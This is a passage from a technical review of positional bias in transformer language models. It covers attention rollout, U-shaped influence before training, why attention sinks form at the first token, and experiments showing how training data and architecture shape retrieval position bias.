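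The mean discrepancy was 0.62 for attention-only rollout, 0.60 with a fixed α of one half, and 0.09 with measured mixing weights. In a 256-token text, a discrepancy of 0.62 is an error of about 158 places, and 0.09 is an error of about 23. The measured profiles were broad and often U-shaped. Measuring influence by blanking out one token at a time gave similar discrepancies of 0.64, 0.63 and 0.10, in the same order.

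How one measures the mixing weight makes a considerable difference. Herasimchyk and colleagues use the lengths of a layer's input, its attention update and their sum:

α = (|sum| + |update| − |input|) / (2 |sum|)

For an input of length 10 and an update of length 2, this estimate gives 0.17 if the two point the same way, 0.11 if they are at right angles and 0 if they point in opposite directions. A simpler ratio, the update's length divided by the sum of the two lengths, gives 0.17 in all three cases. On one collection of text, using the simpler ratio raised the mean discrepancy from 0.10 to 0.24. The discrepancy rose from 0.12 to 0.48 for the largest Qwen2.5 model, but the simpler ratio fitted better for three of the five ALiBi models. The close agreement therefore depends on both residual mixing and this particular way of estimating it.

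The attention matrices also differ between ALiBi and RoPE models. For ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues set all content scores to zero and keep only the mask and the slopes. Even this calculation comes within 0.02 to 0.19 of the measured profile. They could not do this for RoPE models, because without content there is nothing to rotate. Instead, they used measured contributions, which include the value vectors and the output matrix as well as the attention weights. The method that succeeds for RoPE models is therefore a corrected rollout rather than a product of raw attention maps.

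At 2,048 tokens, the advantage of using measured weights over a fixed α of one half shrank for the shallower ALiBi models. In the 30-layer version of BLOOM, the discrepancies were 0.14 and 0.15. For all five RoPE models, the measured weights remained far better than the fixed value.

Herasimchyk and colleagues also intervened on six models, multiplying the output of every attention step by 0.8 or 1.2, and compared the change in influence with the prediction. The shares of the first 26 and last 26 tokens moved in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons, although four of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the predicted changes were too large. In MPT-7B, the predicted increase in the share of the last 26 tokens from weakening attention was 8.9 percentage points, but the actual increase was 1.6. These results are causal evidence that the balance between attention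 and residual connections affects how influence is distributed across tokens. They do not isolate the effect of the attention weights on early tokens, because the intervention scales everything that attention adds.

### A U-shape before training

In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) makes the stronger claim that a U-shape in influence exists before a model has learned anything. The title refers to a pattern that Liu and colleagues named in 2023, in which models tend to answer better when the relevant passage is at the beginning or end of a long prompt.

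In an untrained network the queries and keys are random, so their dot products are close to zero on average and every token attends about equally to all it can see. This is the four-token example with more tokens and layers. Chowdhury derives exact formulas for it, and also a simpler version for long texts. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the text, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end, and let H be the number of layers. Without residual connections, the density of influence at x is

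(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H − 1)!

A density of 1 would mean an even spread. For one layer the formula does give 1 everywhere. For more layers it rises without limit towards the beginning of the text and falls to zero at the end. With residual connections, a separate term appears at the last token alone, with a share of (1 − α)^H, and the rest of the text has the density

Σᵣ C(H, r) αʳ (1 − α)^(H−r) (ln 1/x)^(r−1) / (r − 1)!

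where r, the number of attention steps a signal passes through, runs from 1 to H.

At initialization, attention scores have the same distribution with RoPE as without, because a random vector is equally likely to point in any direction and rotating it does not change that. In an untrained Qwen2 model with 24 layers and 2,048 tokens, the influence profiles with and without RoPE had a rank correlation of 0.99, as did the predicted and measured profiles. Untrained GPT-2 models, which use learned absolute positions, also showed the U-shape. The argument doesn't carry over to ALiBi, though Chowdhury lists it among the methods based on a misunderstanding of the problem. ALiBi's penalties do not depend on queries and keys, so they affect attention before any training. With four tokens and a slope of 1/2, they flattened the profile.

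Chowdhury also describes the middle of the text as a dead zone in which influence is of order 1/(H − 1)!, and the last token as an anchor of ordinary size. For 24 layers, the formulas give these values:

| Mixing weight | Separate term for the last token | Density in the middle (x = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no residual connections) | 0 | 8 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 0.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

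The factorial suppression applies to the network in the first row, which has no residual connections. With residual connections, some signals pass through attention only once, and those spread evenly over the whole text. At α = 0.05 the middle receives 55% of an even share, too much to call it a dead zone. Chowdhury mentions that such paths raise the minimum influence in the middle, but still uses the factorial to describe the complete network. In his measurements of the untrained Qwen2 model, the highest influence was about 100 times the lowest, whereas the factorial predicts 10²² times.

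The last token's anchor is equally sensitive to the mixing weight α. At α = 0.5, its separate term is only 0.00000006. In a text of 2,048 tokens, that is still about 85 times the share of the token just before it, so the influence curve rises at the end, but the last token has almost no influence. A substantial anchor requires a small mixing weight, and at such a weight the middle tokens also keep a non-negligible share of the influence.

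In either case the right arm of the U is a single token, the last one. In the prompt of the judge with two answers, that token is part of neither answer. Suppose the answers have equal length and fill the rest of the prompt. At α = 0.05 and 24 layers, the first answer has about 49% of the influence, the second about 22%, and the last token 29%. So although influence in the untrained network is U-shaped over positions, the first answer has more of it than the second.

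The broad recency in trained models must then come from something else, such as learned attention or a positional encoding. Chowdhury reports that training spreads the peak at the end over the last 10 to 15% of the tokens. In the trained Qwen2 model, the U-shape persisted, with a peak about 1,000 times as high as the trough, and sharp spikes appeared at the boundaries between documents. He takes this as proof that ordinary training does not overcome the original valley. But training might produce a U-shape independently of the original valley, perhaps because the beginnings and ends of texts are useful. Comparing the two curves cannot show which explanation is correct.

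Chowdhury measures how the sum of the scores for all possible next tokens responds to each input token. This measure also has a problem, because adding the same amount to every score changes the sum but not the model's prediction. Before training, this may do little harm because all positions pass through much the same random transformations. In a trained model, however, a token could have a large effect on the sum and none on the prediction.

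Chowdhury objects that an earlier version of Herasimchyk and colleagues' paper takes its mixing weights (α) from trained models, which makes it partly circular to call the resulting profile a product of the architecture. Chowdhury is right that if training sets the mixing weights, a U-shape calculated from them cannot show what the architecture would do untrained. For RoPE models, the attention matrices are learned too. But the prediction is still a real test, because Herasimchyk and colleagues calculate α from the lengths of vectors in an ordinary run of the model and never fit it to the influence they want to predict. They reply that Chowdhury's network is a special case of theirs, with even attention and a constant α, and that it produces a one-token rise instead of the broad curve they measure. Chowdhury's work is the better evidence about untrained models, and theirs is the better evidence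 about trained ones.

Two analyses do not support the word "inevitability", which Chowdhury uses in his conclusion. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a three-token case that satisfies their assumptions but gives the middle token 84% of the rollout, because the last token attends almost entirely to it. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating depth as continuous. The mask can amplify sensitivity to early positions, and residual connections can preserve an existing sensitivity to late ones, but neither mechanism forces a U-shape by itself. The paper proves a U-shape under conditions that are sufficient but not necessary.

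### From rollout to influence and accuracy

Rollout leaves out the feed-forward networks and the normalisation steps. In its original form, it also leaves out the value vectors, so an attention sink counts at its full weight even when it passes on almost nothing. Its shares are never negative, so two contributions cannot cancel out. It holds the attention weights fixed, but changing a token in a real model also changes how later tokens distribute their attention. Chowdhury shows that this effect vanishes in very wide untrained networks, but trained models depend on it whenever they look something up.

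Lee and Clark prove that the sensitivity of one token's vector to another is at most a constant times an entry in the product of the matrices I + A. For two layers of equal attention, that product is four times the half-residual rollout in the example, so the bounds on tokens 1 to 4 are in the ratio 49 : 37 : 31 : 75. These are only upper limits, so a token with a large bound may still have little influence.

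In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) object that rollout does not measure what each position contributes to the prediction. They estimated this contribution layer by layer in four models, sliding a ten-word window along a text so that every word occupied every position. Importance shifted towards the end of the window in deeper layers. The last two positions had about 30 to 40% of it in the early layers, and the last word had nearly all of it in the final layer. The importance of the first positions peaked in the early layers and then declined.

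This does not contradict Wu and colleagues' result that depth favours the first token, because the two describe different things. Rahimi and colleagues score the vector at each position inside a given layer, not the input token that started there. Since the model predicts the next word from the last vector alone, all the importance must be at the last position after the final layer. Rollout behaves in the same way. In the attention-only example, position 1 accounts for 25/48 of the result at the input, 1/4 after the first layer and nothing after the second, because by then its content has moved into the last vector.

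Even a perfect measure of average influence would not measure accuracy. Chowdhury states that his quantity does not directly measure retrieval, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between their profiles and task performance to future work. An average profile averages over content, but answering a question depends on content, so a position with little average influence can still determine the answer. If token 3 in the example held the answer and the last token's attention score for it were 5 points higher than for each of the other three tokens, token 3 would receive 98% of the attention in that layer instead of 25%.

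## Why the first token draws attention: proofs and interventions

A causal mask favours early tokens even when every head spreads its attention evenly. In trained models, however, many heads score the first token so far above the rest that it receives most of the attention weight, which the mask alone does not explain. Proposed explanations involve the softmax, the depth of the network and what the early layers do to the first token's vector. These explanations are partly compatible because some address how a model forms this concentration of attention, called a sink, while others address how the sink benefits the model.

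### Heads that need to do nothing

Attention weights sum to 1, so a head cannot ignore every token. If it has nothing useful to add, it can keep its output small by attending to a token with a short value vector. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that appears to work this way. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise it attends to the BOS token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the BOS token the shortest, so the head changes a token's representation a lot after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere.

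*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a softmax model needs an attention sink to solve the following task. Every text starts with a BOS token and contains one trigger token, and all tokens except BOS carry random numbers. The model must output the average of the vectors from token 2 through the trigger when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

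Suppose the trigger is token 5. At token 4, equal scores would give each of the four visible tokens a weight of 1/4, and the output would contain a lot of random content. To reduce the combined weight of the three content tokens to 1%, the head has to score BOS about 5.7 points above each of them.

Putting the head's weight on an ordinary token instead would be harmless only if that token's value vector were close to zero. But the head applies the same value matrix at every position, so the token's content would then be missing at the trigger too. Ran-Milo compares two texts that differ only in such a token. The correct averages at the trigger differ, but the model's outputs are nearly the same, so at least one output is wrong. In a one-layer model, as the largest error approaches zero, the weight on BOS must therefore approach 1 at every token except the trigger. For deeper models, the theorem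 guarantees only that almost every text produces a sink in at least one layer at one or more positions.

ReLU attention does not have this problem. It sets negative scores to zero, keeps positive ones as they are, and divides by the number of tokens after BOS instead of by the sum. A head can score the trigger's query 1 with each of tokens 2 to 5 and score every other pair zero. At the trigger, those four tokens then get a weight of 1/4 each, which gives the required average. Everywhere else, the weights and the output are all zero. Ran-Milo trained small models on texts of 16 tokens. At positions other than the trigger, the one-layer softmax model put nearly all its weight on BOS, while the ReLU model put almost none there.

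The theorem applies to any attention whose weights sum to more than some fixed minimum, as long as adding a token never raises another token's weight. It does not show that predicting ordinary text is a task of this kind. In the theorem's task, BOS is also the only token without content, so the proof explains why a head needs a harmless token, but it explains less well why that token is so often the first word when a text has no BOS.

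### Keeping tokens from mixing

Each attention step averages vectors, which makes them more alike, and a deep network repeats this in every layer. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks counteract this "over-mixing". They bound how much changing one token can affect another by adding up the attention weights along every route between them, much as rollout does. Weight on a sink carries almost no information between the other tokens.

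In the four-token example with half-strength residual connections, even attention gave tokens 1 to 4 shares of 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39 in the last vector. If tokens 2 to 4 each give token 1 an attention weight of 0.9 and split the rest evenly, the shares become 0.70, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.27. If token 1's value vector is also close to zero, its 0.70 share adds almost nothing, and token 4's vector makes up 88% of what remains. A sink at the first token can therefore reduce the influence of tokens 2 and 3, even though they are also early tokens.

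To test the over-mixing account, Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and tracked how far the change spread through Gemma 7B's hidden states. When they removed the BOS token, the change spread much further and the attention maps became smoother, as the account predicts. But removing BOS may also damage the model in other ways. Some small models they trained predicted text very badly without it.

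The account also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads had an average weight above 0.8 on BOS in the model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Models with 120 million parameters had almost no sinks when trained on 128-token contexts and many more when trained on longer ones, with similar losses.

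Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that named massive activations, obtained a different result in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. Their 7-billion-parameter models had sink rates of 42%, 46% and 46% with maximum contexts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. They then trained a model with a loss that counted only positions from 1,024 to 4,096. Its sink rate was 13%, and its perplexity was 10.1, the same as that of the ordinary model. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for the prediction. The models in the two studies differ greatly in size and training, so both trends may be real. But the 13% sink rate counts against Barbero and colleagues' stronger claim that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts.

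### How the first token gets its key

The causal mask leaves the first token with only itself to attend to. Its attention output is therefore the same fixed linear function of its own vector in every text. Sun and colleagues followed what happens next in Llama and Qwen models. The early layers turn the first token's vector towards a particular direction s, and a feed-forward network then amplifies whatever lies along it. In a few coordinates, its output for a normalised input h is approximately

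λ (s · h)²

where λ is very large. Because of the square, a vector with ten times as much of itself along s produces an output a hundred times as large. The coordinates concerned share nearly the same s, so their massive activations appear together and in fixed proportions. After normalisation, little remains except those coordinates, and the token's keys are almost the same whatever the token was. A head has a sink if its queries lie closer to this constant key than to the keys of ordinary tokens.

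Sun and colleagues tested seven models by placing every token in the vocabulary at the start of a text. In each model, more than 98% of the tokens produced massive activations there. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose vectors had probably changed little during training. Full stops and linebreaks attend strongly to themselves in the early layers, so they can produce massive activations in the same way at later positions.

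For this to work, the feed-forward network needs some signal that a vector came from one token and not from a mixture. Peng and colleagues suggest that the signal is length. They assume that all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine c with a common axis, and are otherwise random. If pⱼ is the weight on token j, the expected squared length of the attention output is

c² + (1 − c²) Σⱼ pⱼ²

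With c = 0.5, this is 1 for a token that attends only to itself and 0.30 for one that spreads its attention evenly over 16 tokens. The same decline appears in Llama 3.1 8B, where the average length of the first layer's attention output is 0.87 at the first token and 0.63 sixteen places later.

Massive activations often produce a sink, but a sink can form without them. In Sun and colleagues' ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, the largest activation was 3,818 and the sink rate was 46%. Changing where the model normalises its vectors reduced the largest activation to 92 but left the sink rate at 42%. Replacing normalisation with a bounded function of each coordinate gave a largest activation of 153 and a sink rate of 61%.

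GPT-2 produces its attention sink in yet another way, according to Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*. The model has a learned vector for each position and a learned bias, a constant that each head adds to every query. In texts of 40 tokens, tokens in the second half gave the first token an average weight of 0.56 in layers 4 to 11. Setting the first token's embedding to zero did not change this weight, but giving that token the second position's vector reduced it to 0.02. The first token still attended only to itself, so self-attention is not enough to produce the sink in GPT-2. Removing the query biases reduced the weight to 0.25. Since Llama has sinks without learned position vectors or query biases, Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce sinks in different ways.

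### Making a sink in the middle of a text

The first token is often a BOS token, has the first positional encoding, and can attend only to itself. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) changed these properties one at a time in five models that use RoPE. They used 100 passages of 64 tokens each and kept Gu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3.

To test the BOS token's role, they swapped it with the sixteenth token of the passage. In Llama-2-7B, 76% of heads then had a sink at the relocated BOS token, but 92% still had one at the first position, which now held an ordinary token. (A head can count in both figures, since two tokens can each receive average attention above 0.3.) The figures were 43% at the BOS token and 89% at the first position for Llama-3.2-3B, and 64% and 17% for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Both the BOS token and the first position can produce a sink, and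 how often each does so varies between models.

For the other tests, Kiya and colleagues left out the BOS token. They gave the first token's key the RoPE rotation of a randomly chosen later position, which hardly changed the sink rate in four models and raised it in Mistral. In a separate test, they made token 16 attend only to itself in every layer, as the first token has to:

| Model | First token, normal | First token, key's position changed | Token 16, normal | Token 16, attending only to itself |
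|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 93% | 0.7% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92% | 91% | 0.1% | 74% |
| Qwen2-7B | 82% | 79% | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 73% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3% | 15% | 3.7% | 15% |

The later tokens must have started to attend to token 16, because the weight that the intervention itself adds is too small to explain the last column. Token 16's weight on itself is one of 49 weights in the average, so setting it to 1 contributes only about 0.02, far below the threshold. When Kiya and colleagues restricted the intervention to the first three layers, they still obtained at least 90% of the full effect. In the middle or late layers, it did almost nothing. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that early layers set the first token apart, and it is stronger evidence because the same word in the same place becomes a sink or not depending on what it is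 allowed to attend to.

The RoPE test is less complete because it changes the first token's key but not the queries compared with it. It therefore cannot rule out every contribution from the positional encoding.

Kiya and colleagues propose that self-attention matters because it leaves a single value vector unmixed, a state they call value-non-mixing. A token is in this state if every token it attends to has the same value vector as the token itself. The attention output is then that vector, however the weights are distributed.

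A text that repeats one token is also in this state, without any intervention. In Llama-3.2-3B, such texts produced massive activations at every position, but the attention was spread out and the sink rate was zero. Every copy had the special state, so none stood out. This fits the sink rates of zero that Gu and colleagues found for repeated tokens.

Kiya and colleagues then put one different token into the repeated text. When it came second, the sink rate at the first token was 80%. Only the first token was still unmixed, since all later tokens drew on two different value vectors. When the different token came third, the first two tokens were both unmixed, and the sink rate at the first was 69%. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 reduced the 69% to 2%, presumably because the two identical tokens shared the weight.

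The results for Llama-2-7B were similar, and those for Qwen2-7B were somewhat weaker. In Mistral, the rate at the first token was only 7% to 16%, depending on the different token's position. In Pythia it never exceeded 0.6%, although making token 16 attend only to itself had produced a rate of 47%. Both methods leave the value vector unmixed, so something else must matter too in Pythia. The repeated text may be too unlike anything in the model's training data.

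### When removing BOS removes the sink

Barbero and colleagues report that some models lose the sink entirely without the BOS token. They trained small models on 30 billion tokens and varied how they packed documents into contexts of 2,048 tokens. One arrangement let tokens attend to earlier documents in the same context, while the other used a mask to restrict them to their own document. "BOS always first" means that every training context began with the BOS token and all tokens could attend to it.

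| Attention in training | BOS in training | Test input | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across documents | None | Text only | 65% | 2.70 |
| Across documents | Always first | BOS and text | 91% | 2.69 |
| Across documents | Always first | Text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Within documents | None | Text only | 28% | 2.67 |
| Within documents | Before each document | BOS and text | 83% | 2.67 |
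| Within documents | Before each document | Text only | 50% | 2.68 |
| Within documents | Always first | BOS and text | 91% | 2.67 |
| Within documents | Always first | Text only | 0% | 7.78 |

A model whose training contexts never began with an ordinary word did not form a sink on one later. A loss of 7.56 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,900, compared with about 15 for a loss of 2.69. For the model trained with the marker before each document, removing the marker lowered the sink rate from 83% to 50% and hardly affected the loss. This is probably because fixed-length contexts often start in the middle of a document, so this model's training included ordinary words in first position.

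Kiya and colleagues found the same split between Mistral and Llama as Peng and colleagues did. Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose sink depends on the BOS marker, resembles the models with BOS always first, while the Llama models resemble those that formed a sink on whatever token came first.

Mistral differs from the small models in its loss. On texts of at most 64 tokens, Peng and colleagues measured a loss of 2.44 with the BOS token and 2.39 without it, so Mistral predicted slightly better even though it lost nearly all its first-token sinks. It may have moved the attention weight to sinks later in the text. Peng and colleagues attribute the sinks' dependence on the BOS token to Mistral's training with a sliding window, in which the first token soon drops out of range, but they do not test this explanation.

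### Giving heads another way to do nothing

If heads use a sink to switch themselves off, a model with an explicit off switch should not need the sink. Gated attention adds such a switch by multiplying each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's representation. In the 15-billion-parameter model that Rizwan and colleagues cite, separate gates for each head removed most of the attention weight on the first token, whereas a gate shared by all heads left it at 30.1%. Gating did not have this effect in Rizwan and colleagues' own models, which were much smaller.

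Sun and colleagues repeated the test with 7-billion-parameter models and varied what the gate depends on. The sink rate without a gate was 46%. A separate gate for each head reduced it to 6%, and one for each channel to 4.5%, with almost no change in perplexity. The rate stayed at 41% or 42% with a learned constant gate and at 41% with a gate that depended only on position. To remove most sinks, the gate therefore has to respond to the current context, as the apostrophe head does. This is some of the best evidence that sinks in language models serve the function that Ran-Milo's theorem describes.

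Removing sinks is not the only way to improve a model, however. Peng and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and compared gating with a method that strengthens the sink. Their method reserves a few coordinates for the first token and the rest for all other tokens, which makes the first token easy to recognise. These are the results at the lowest of their three learning rates:

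| Model | Sink rate | Average score on six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54% | 52.3 |
| Gated attention | 0.5% | 54.6 |
| Reserved coordinates | 71% | 54.6 |

The two modified models also had nearly equal scores at the other learning rates, so a high sink rate is neither good nor bad for a model in itself. Both changes may give heads an easy way to contribute nothing, while the ordinary model may have to use part of its training to develop one.

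OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a learned sink. Each head has a learned number b, which enters the denominator of the softmax but has no token and no value vector:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ))

With four scores of 0 and b = 6, the weights on the four tokens sum to only 0.01, and the head's output is close to zero. Because the total can get arbitrarily close to zero, Ran-Milo's theorem does not apply.

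Sinks are still common enough in new architectures to affect their engineering. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 109-billion-parameter model that reads only part of a long context. For each token, every group of heads reads 16 blocks of 128 tokens, selected by a component trained to imitate the main attention weights. This component can select the same early block for nearly every token, so Lai and colleagues had to divide the work on such blocks among many processing units. The early block is selected often because it receives a lot of attention weight, which may have little to do with how useful its words are.

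### Is the early content used?

Most of the evidence suggests that a sink depends little on the first token's content. GPT-2 keeps its sink when that token's embedding is set to zero. In Llama and Qwen, almost any token develops the same massive activations in first position, and after normalisation little remains of its representation apart from them. LLaMA2-7B also predicts equally well when these activations are replaced with their average values, so it needs them to be present, whichever token produced them.

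There is still a case for the opposite answer. In the earliest layers, before the sink forms, the first token's representation still identifies the word, and other tokens can use that information. Heads without a sink may also use it later. Rizwan and colleagues mention a competing interpretation, in which the model stores information at sinks and retrieves it later. But a causal mask prevents the first token from receiving information from later words, so it cannot store anything about them. This interpretation is more plausible for sinks that form further into a text.

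A sink can also affect the output by taking weight from other tokens, as token 1 does in the three-token example. If the sink's weight drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the total weight on the other tokens rises from 0.1 to 0.7, so their contribution can be seven times as large. The sink's weight then controls how much the head adds, and that amount may well depend on the content of the answers in a judge's prompt.

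The first token contains no information about which answer came first. It attends only to itself, so if the prompt begins with the same marker in both orders, swapping the answers leaves its hidden state, key and value vectors unchanged in every layer. The vectors for the instruction tokens before the first answer don't change either. Any difference between the judge's two verdicts must therefore come from later tokens, including how strongly they attend to the sink. A sink at a full stop inside an answer can contain information about the order, because its state can depend on everything before it.

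## Training experiments on positional encodings and the order of information in the data

A language model judging two answers may favour the first because of its architecture, or because the better answer usually came first in its training data. Studying a finished model does little to separate these causes, because its developers trained one architecture on one huge collection of text. Several groups have therefore trained or retrained models on data in which they control where the useful information appears.

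### Eight items and eight labels

Wu and colleagues tested their theory of depth and masking on small networks made of attention layers and a final classifier. Each sequence has eight items, each followed by its label, and ends with a query item. The network has to give the label of an item from the same class as the query. The items are 64-number vectors drawn from 2,048 classes, and there are 32 labels. The test sequences use new classes with random labels, so the network must find the answer in the sequence rather than recall it from training.

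To measure position bias, Wu and colleagues put the same item in two places, a and b, with the correct label in only one of them. They then swap the correct place and compare:

gap(a, b) = accuracy with the correct label at a − accuracy with the correct label at b

The two items are identical, so only their positions can determine which label the network gives. If it gives the earlier item's label 70% of the time and the later item's 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points.

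In the first experiment, the matching item was equally likely to be in any of the eight places during training, so the data did not favour any of them. Deeper networks still favoured the beginning more than shallower ones did, whichever positional encoding they had. The gap between the fourth and eighth places was notably smaller than the gaps involving the first. RoPE weakened the preference for the beginning, and an ALiBi-style penalty weakened it much more, as the theory predicts. However, the penalty was very steep. Its slope was 0.8, while the slopes in an eight-head ALiBi model are at most 1/2.

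In the second experiment, the answer was in either the first or the last place, with equal probability. Two-layer networks with sinusoidal encodings or RoPE learned to favour both ends, with or without a causal mask. Networks with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned to favour only the first place. They also learned to favour the beginning when the training answers were always in the middle or always at the end, while networks with positional encodings learned to favour the place where the answers were.

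This result may arise because a causal mask marks the beginning of a sequence more clearly than the end. In a head that spreads its attention evenly, a token's weight on itself falls from 1 to 1/2 between the first and second tokens, but only from 1/16 to 1/17 between the sixteenth and seventeenth. Wu and colleagues conclude that the mask does not imitate a positional encoding, contrary to earlier suggestions. Their conclusion may hold only for small networks, since Haviv and colleagues' much larger model did almost as well without positional encodings as with them.

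Accuracy was U-shaped only when the training answers were at both ends. This is compatible with the U-shape that Chowdhury found in untrained networks, because that curve rose on the right only at the last token, which in this experiment is the query.

### Recalling lists of words

People tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from scratch on two memory tasks from psychology, using lists of 64 nouns. In free recall, the model has to output the whole list in any order. In running span, it has to output the last n words, where n varies from 1 to 7. If every n is equally likely, the last word is needed in every trial, while the seventh from the end is needed in only one trial out of seven. A third task combines the two.

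After free-recall training, all three models recalled almost every word, so accuracy hardly depended on position. The models showed primacy in the order of recall, as they tended to start with the first word and continue in list order. After running-span training, they recalled words near the end better. After combined training, the accuracy of the GPT-2 models was U-shaped across list positions. Llama still recalled nearly everything, but it now started from either end of the list.

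Salvatore and colleagues interpret primacy as an optimal adaptation to a task that needs every word equally. But they shuffled the target lists during training, so an ideal model would give every word about the same probability of coming first. Starting with the first word departs from that ideal, though perhaps not by much, because a model that always outputs the most probable word will start with the first noun even if it is only slightly more probable than the others.

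The same free-recall training produced strong primacy in a recurrent network, which reads a list one word at a time, but none in T5, whose encoder has no causal mask. T5 began recall at any position in the list with about equal probability. Since T5 also writes its output one word at a time, the difference in primacy probably comes from how the models read the list. The evidence is limited, though, because only one model of each kind was tested and the two differ in many other ways.

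Salvatore and colleagues then disrupted the attention sinks by applying dropout, which randomly sets values to zero, to the whole of each layer with an average attention weight above 0.8 on the first token. Primacy disappeared in the free-recall and combined tasks, but the running-span task showed no significant change.

The intervention disrupted every head in those layers, including any without a sink, so it does not establish that the sink causes primacy. In the GPT-2 models, recall also fell across the entire list. A more specific test on GPT-2 Small disrupted attention at one position at a time. Disrupting the first position damaged recall of the whole list, while disrupting later positions damaged only recall of nearby words. This is the expected result if heads switch off by attending to the sink and malfunction without it. A start marker also precedes the first noun, so the sink need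 not contain any of the words to be recalled.

The U-shape also appeared in a task closer to ordinary language modelling, in which the models had to continue an excerpt from a list of symbols. Some questions were drawn evenly from the whole list and others mostly from its last seven symbols. As in the combined recall task, only the end of the list was tested more often, so the right arm of the U came from the data and the left arm from how the model processes the list. Wu and colleagues found that a U-shape required answers at both ends, but they did not train on this mixture, so their finding does not contradict this result.

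### Retrievers with and without a causal mask

In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) ran a similar test on eight pretrained models. A dense retriever turns a question and each document into vectors and ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the question's. Many retrievers rank a document lower when the relevant passage comes late in it.

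Four of the eight models are encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. The proofs that influence drifts towards the first token depend on a causal mask, so if an encoder favours early content, the bias must have another cause, such as its positional encoding or training data. The other four models are decoders with a causal mask. If training can make them favour the end of a document, the mask does not determine the direction of the bias.

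To build the training data, Yu and colleagues divided Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had GPT-4o-mini write questions that could be answered from only one part. They kept a question only if three other models all matched it to the intended part by a clear margin. They fine-tuned (trained further) each model on four sets of about 41,000 questions. In three of the sets, the evidence was always at the beginning, middle, or end of the document, respectively, and in the fourth it was evenly divided among those positions. The sets had the same mix of document lengths.

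In all 32 runs, the bias followed the data. The effect even carried over to another language. Yu and colleagues tested versions of Qwen3-0.6B, all fine-tuned only on English, on 66,639 Korean questions written by people. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and are higher when the right document ranks nearer the top. The columns show the character at which the answer starts:

| Evidence in training | 0–99 | 100–199 | 200–299 | 300–399 | 400–499 | 500 or later |
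|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Middle | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| End | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Evenly divided | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

Position sensitivity is 1 minus the ratio of the lowest score to the highest. In the table it is 0.53 for the model trained on early evidence and 0.17 for the one trained on balanced evidence. Across three benchmarks, balanced data reduced it by 56–87%, but this compares each balanced model with the most sensitive of its three skewed versions. On the benchmark that included all eight models, the reduction was 52–86% relative to the version trained on early evidence and 39–76% relative to the least sensitive skewed version. The benefit is large even in the last comparison, and average retrieval quality was about as good as with the best skewed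 training, or better.

The models could have learned to prefer the kind of content found at the beginning or end of an article. To check, Yu and colleagues moved the same passage between the three parts of a document. In the skewed versions of two models, position explained 67–98% of the variation in average scores, compared with at most 2% in the balanced versions.

Yu and colleagues also removed the positional encodings from BERT, so it could not tell the order of tokens. Training it on early or late evidence then produced almost no directional bias, although it could still retrieve documents. Data can therefore create a position bias only if the architecture lets the model detect position.

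Some earlier tendencies remained after the fine-tuning. GPT-2-medium ranked documents as its training data would predict. But when Yu and colleagues moved a relevant passage through ten positions in a document, the document's vector was closest to the question's when the passage came last, even after training on documents with the evidence near the start.

### Real texts put key facts early

Most training collections are not balanced in where evidence appears within documents. Yu and colleagues report that evidence is strongly concentrated near the beginning of documents in the standard benchmarks FEVER and HotpotQA. Their models trained on early evidence averaged 0.49 on FEVER, compared with 0.36 for those trained on balanced data. A developer choosing between retrievers by FEVER score would therefore pick the more biased ones. On SciFact, where evidence is more spread out, the models trained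 on balanced data did better.

In Yu and colleagues' Wikipedia data, 70% of the questions that passed the filter were about the first third of an article. This figure may overstate how many key facts come early, because the opening usually names the article's subject, which may make questions about the opening easier to match. Yu and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that news articles put the main facts first, and that relevant passages come early in MS MARCO, a collection often used to train retrievers.

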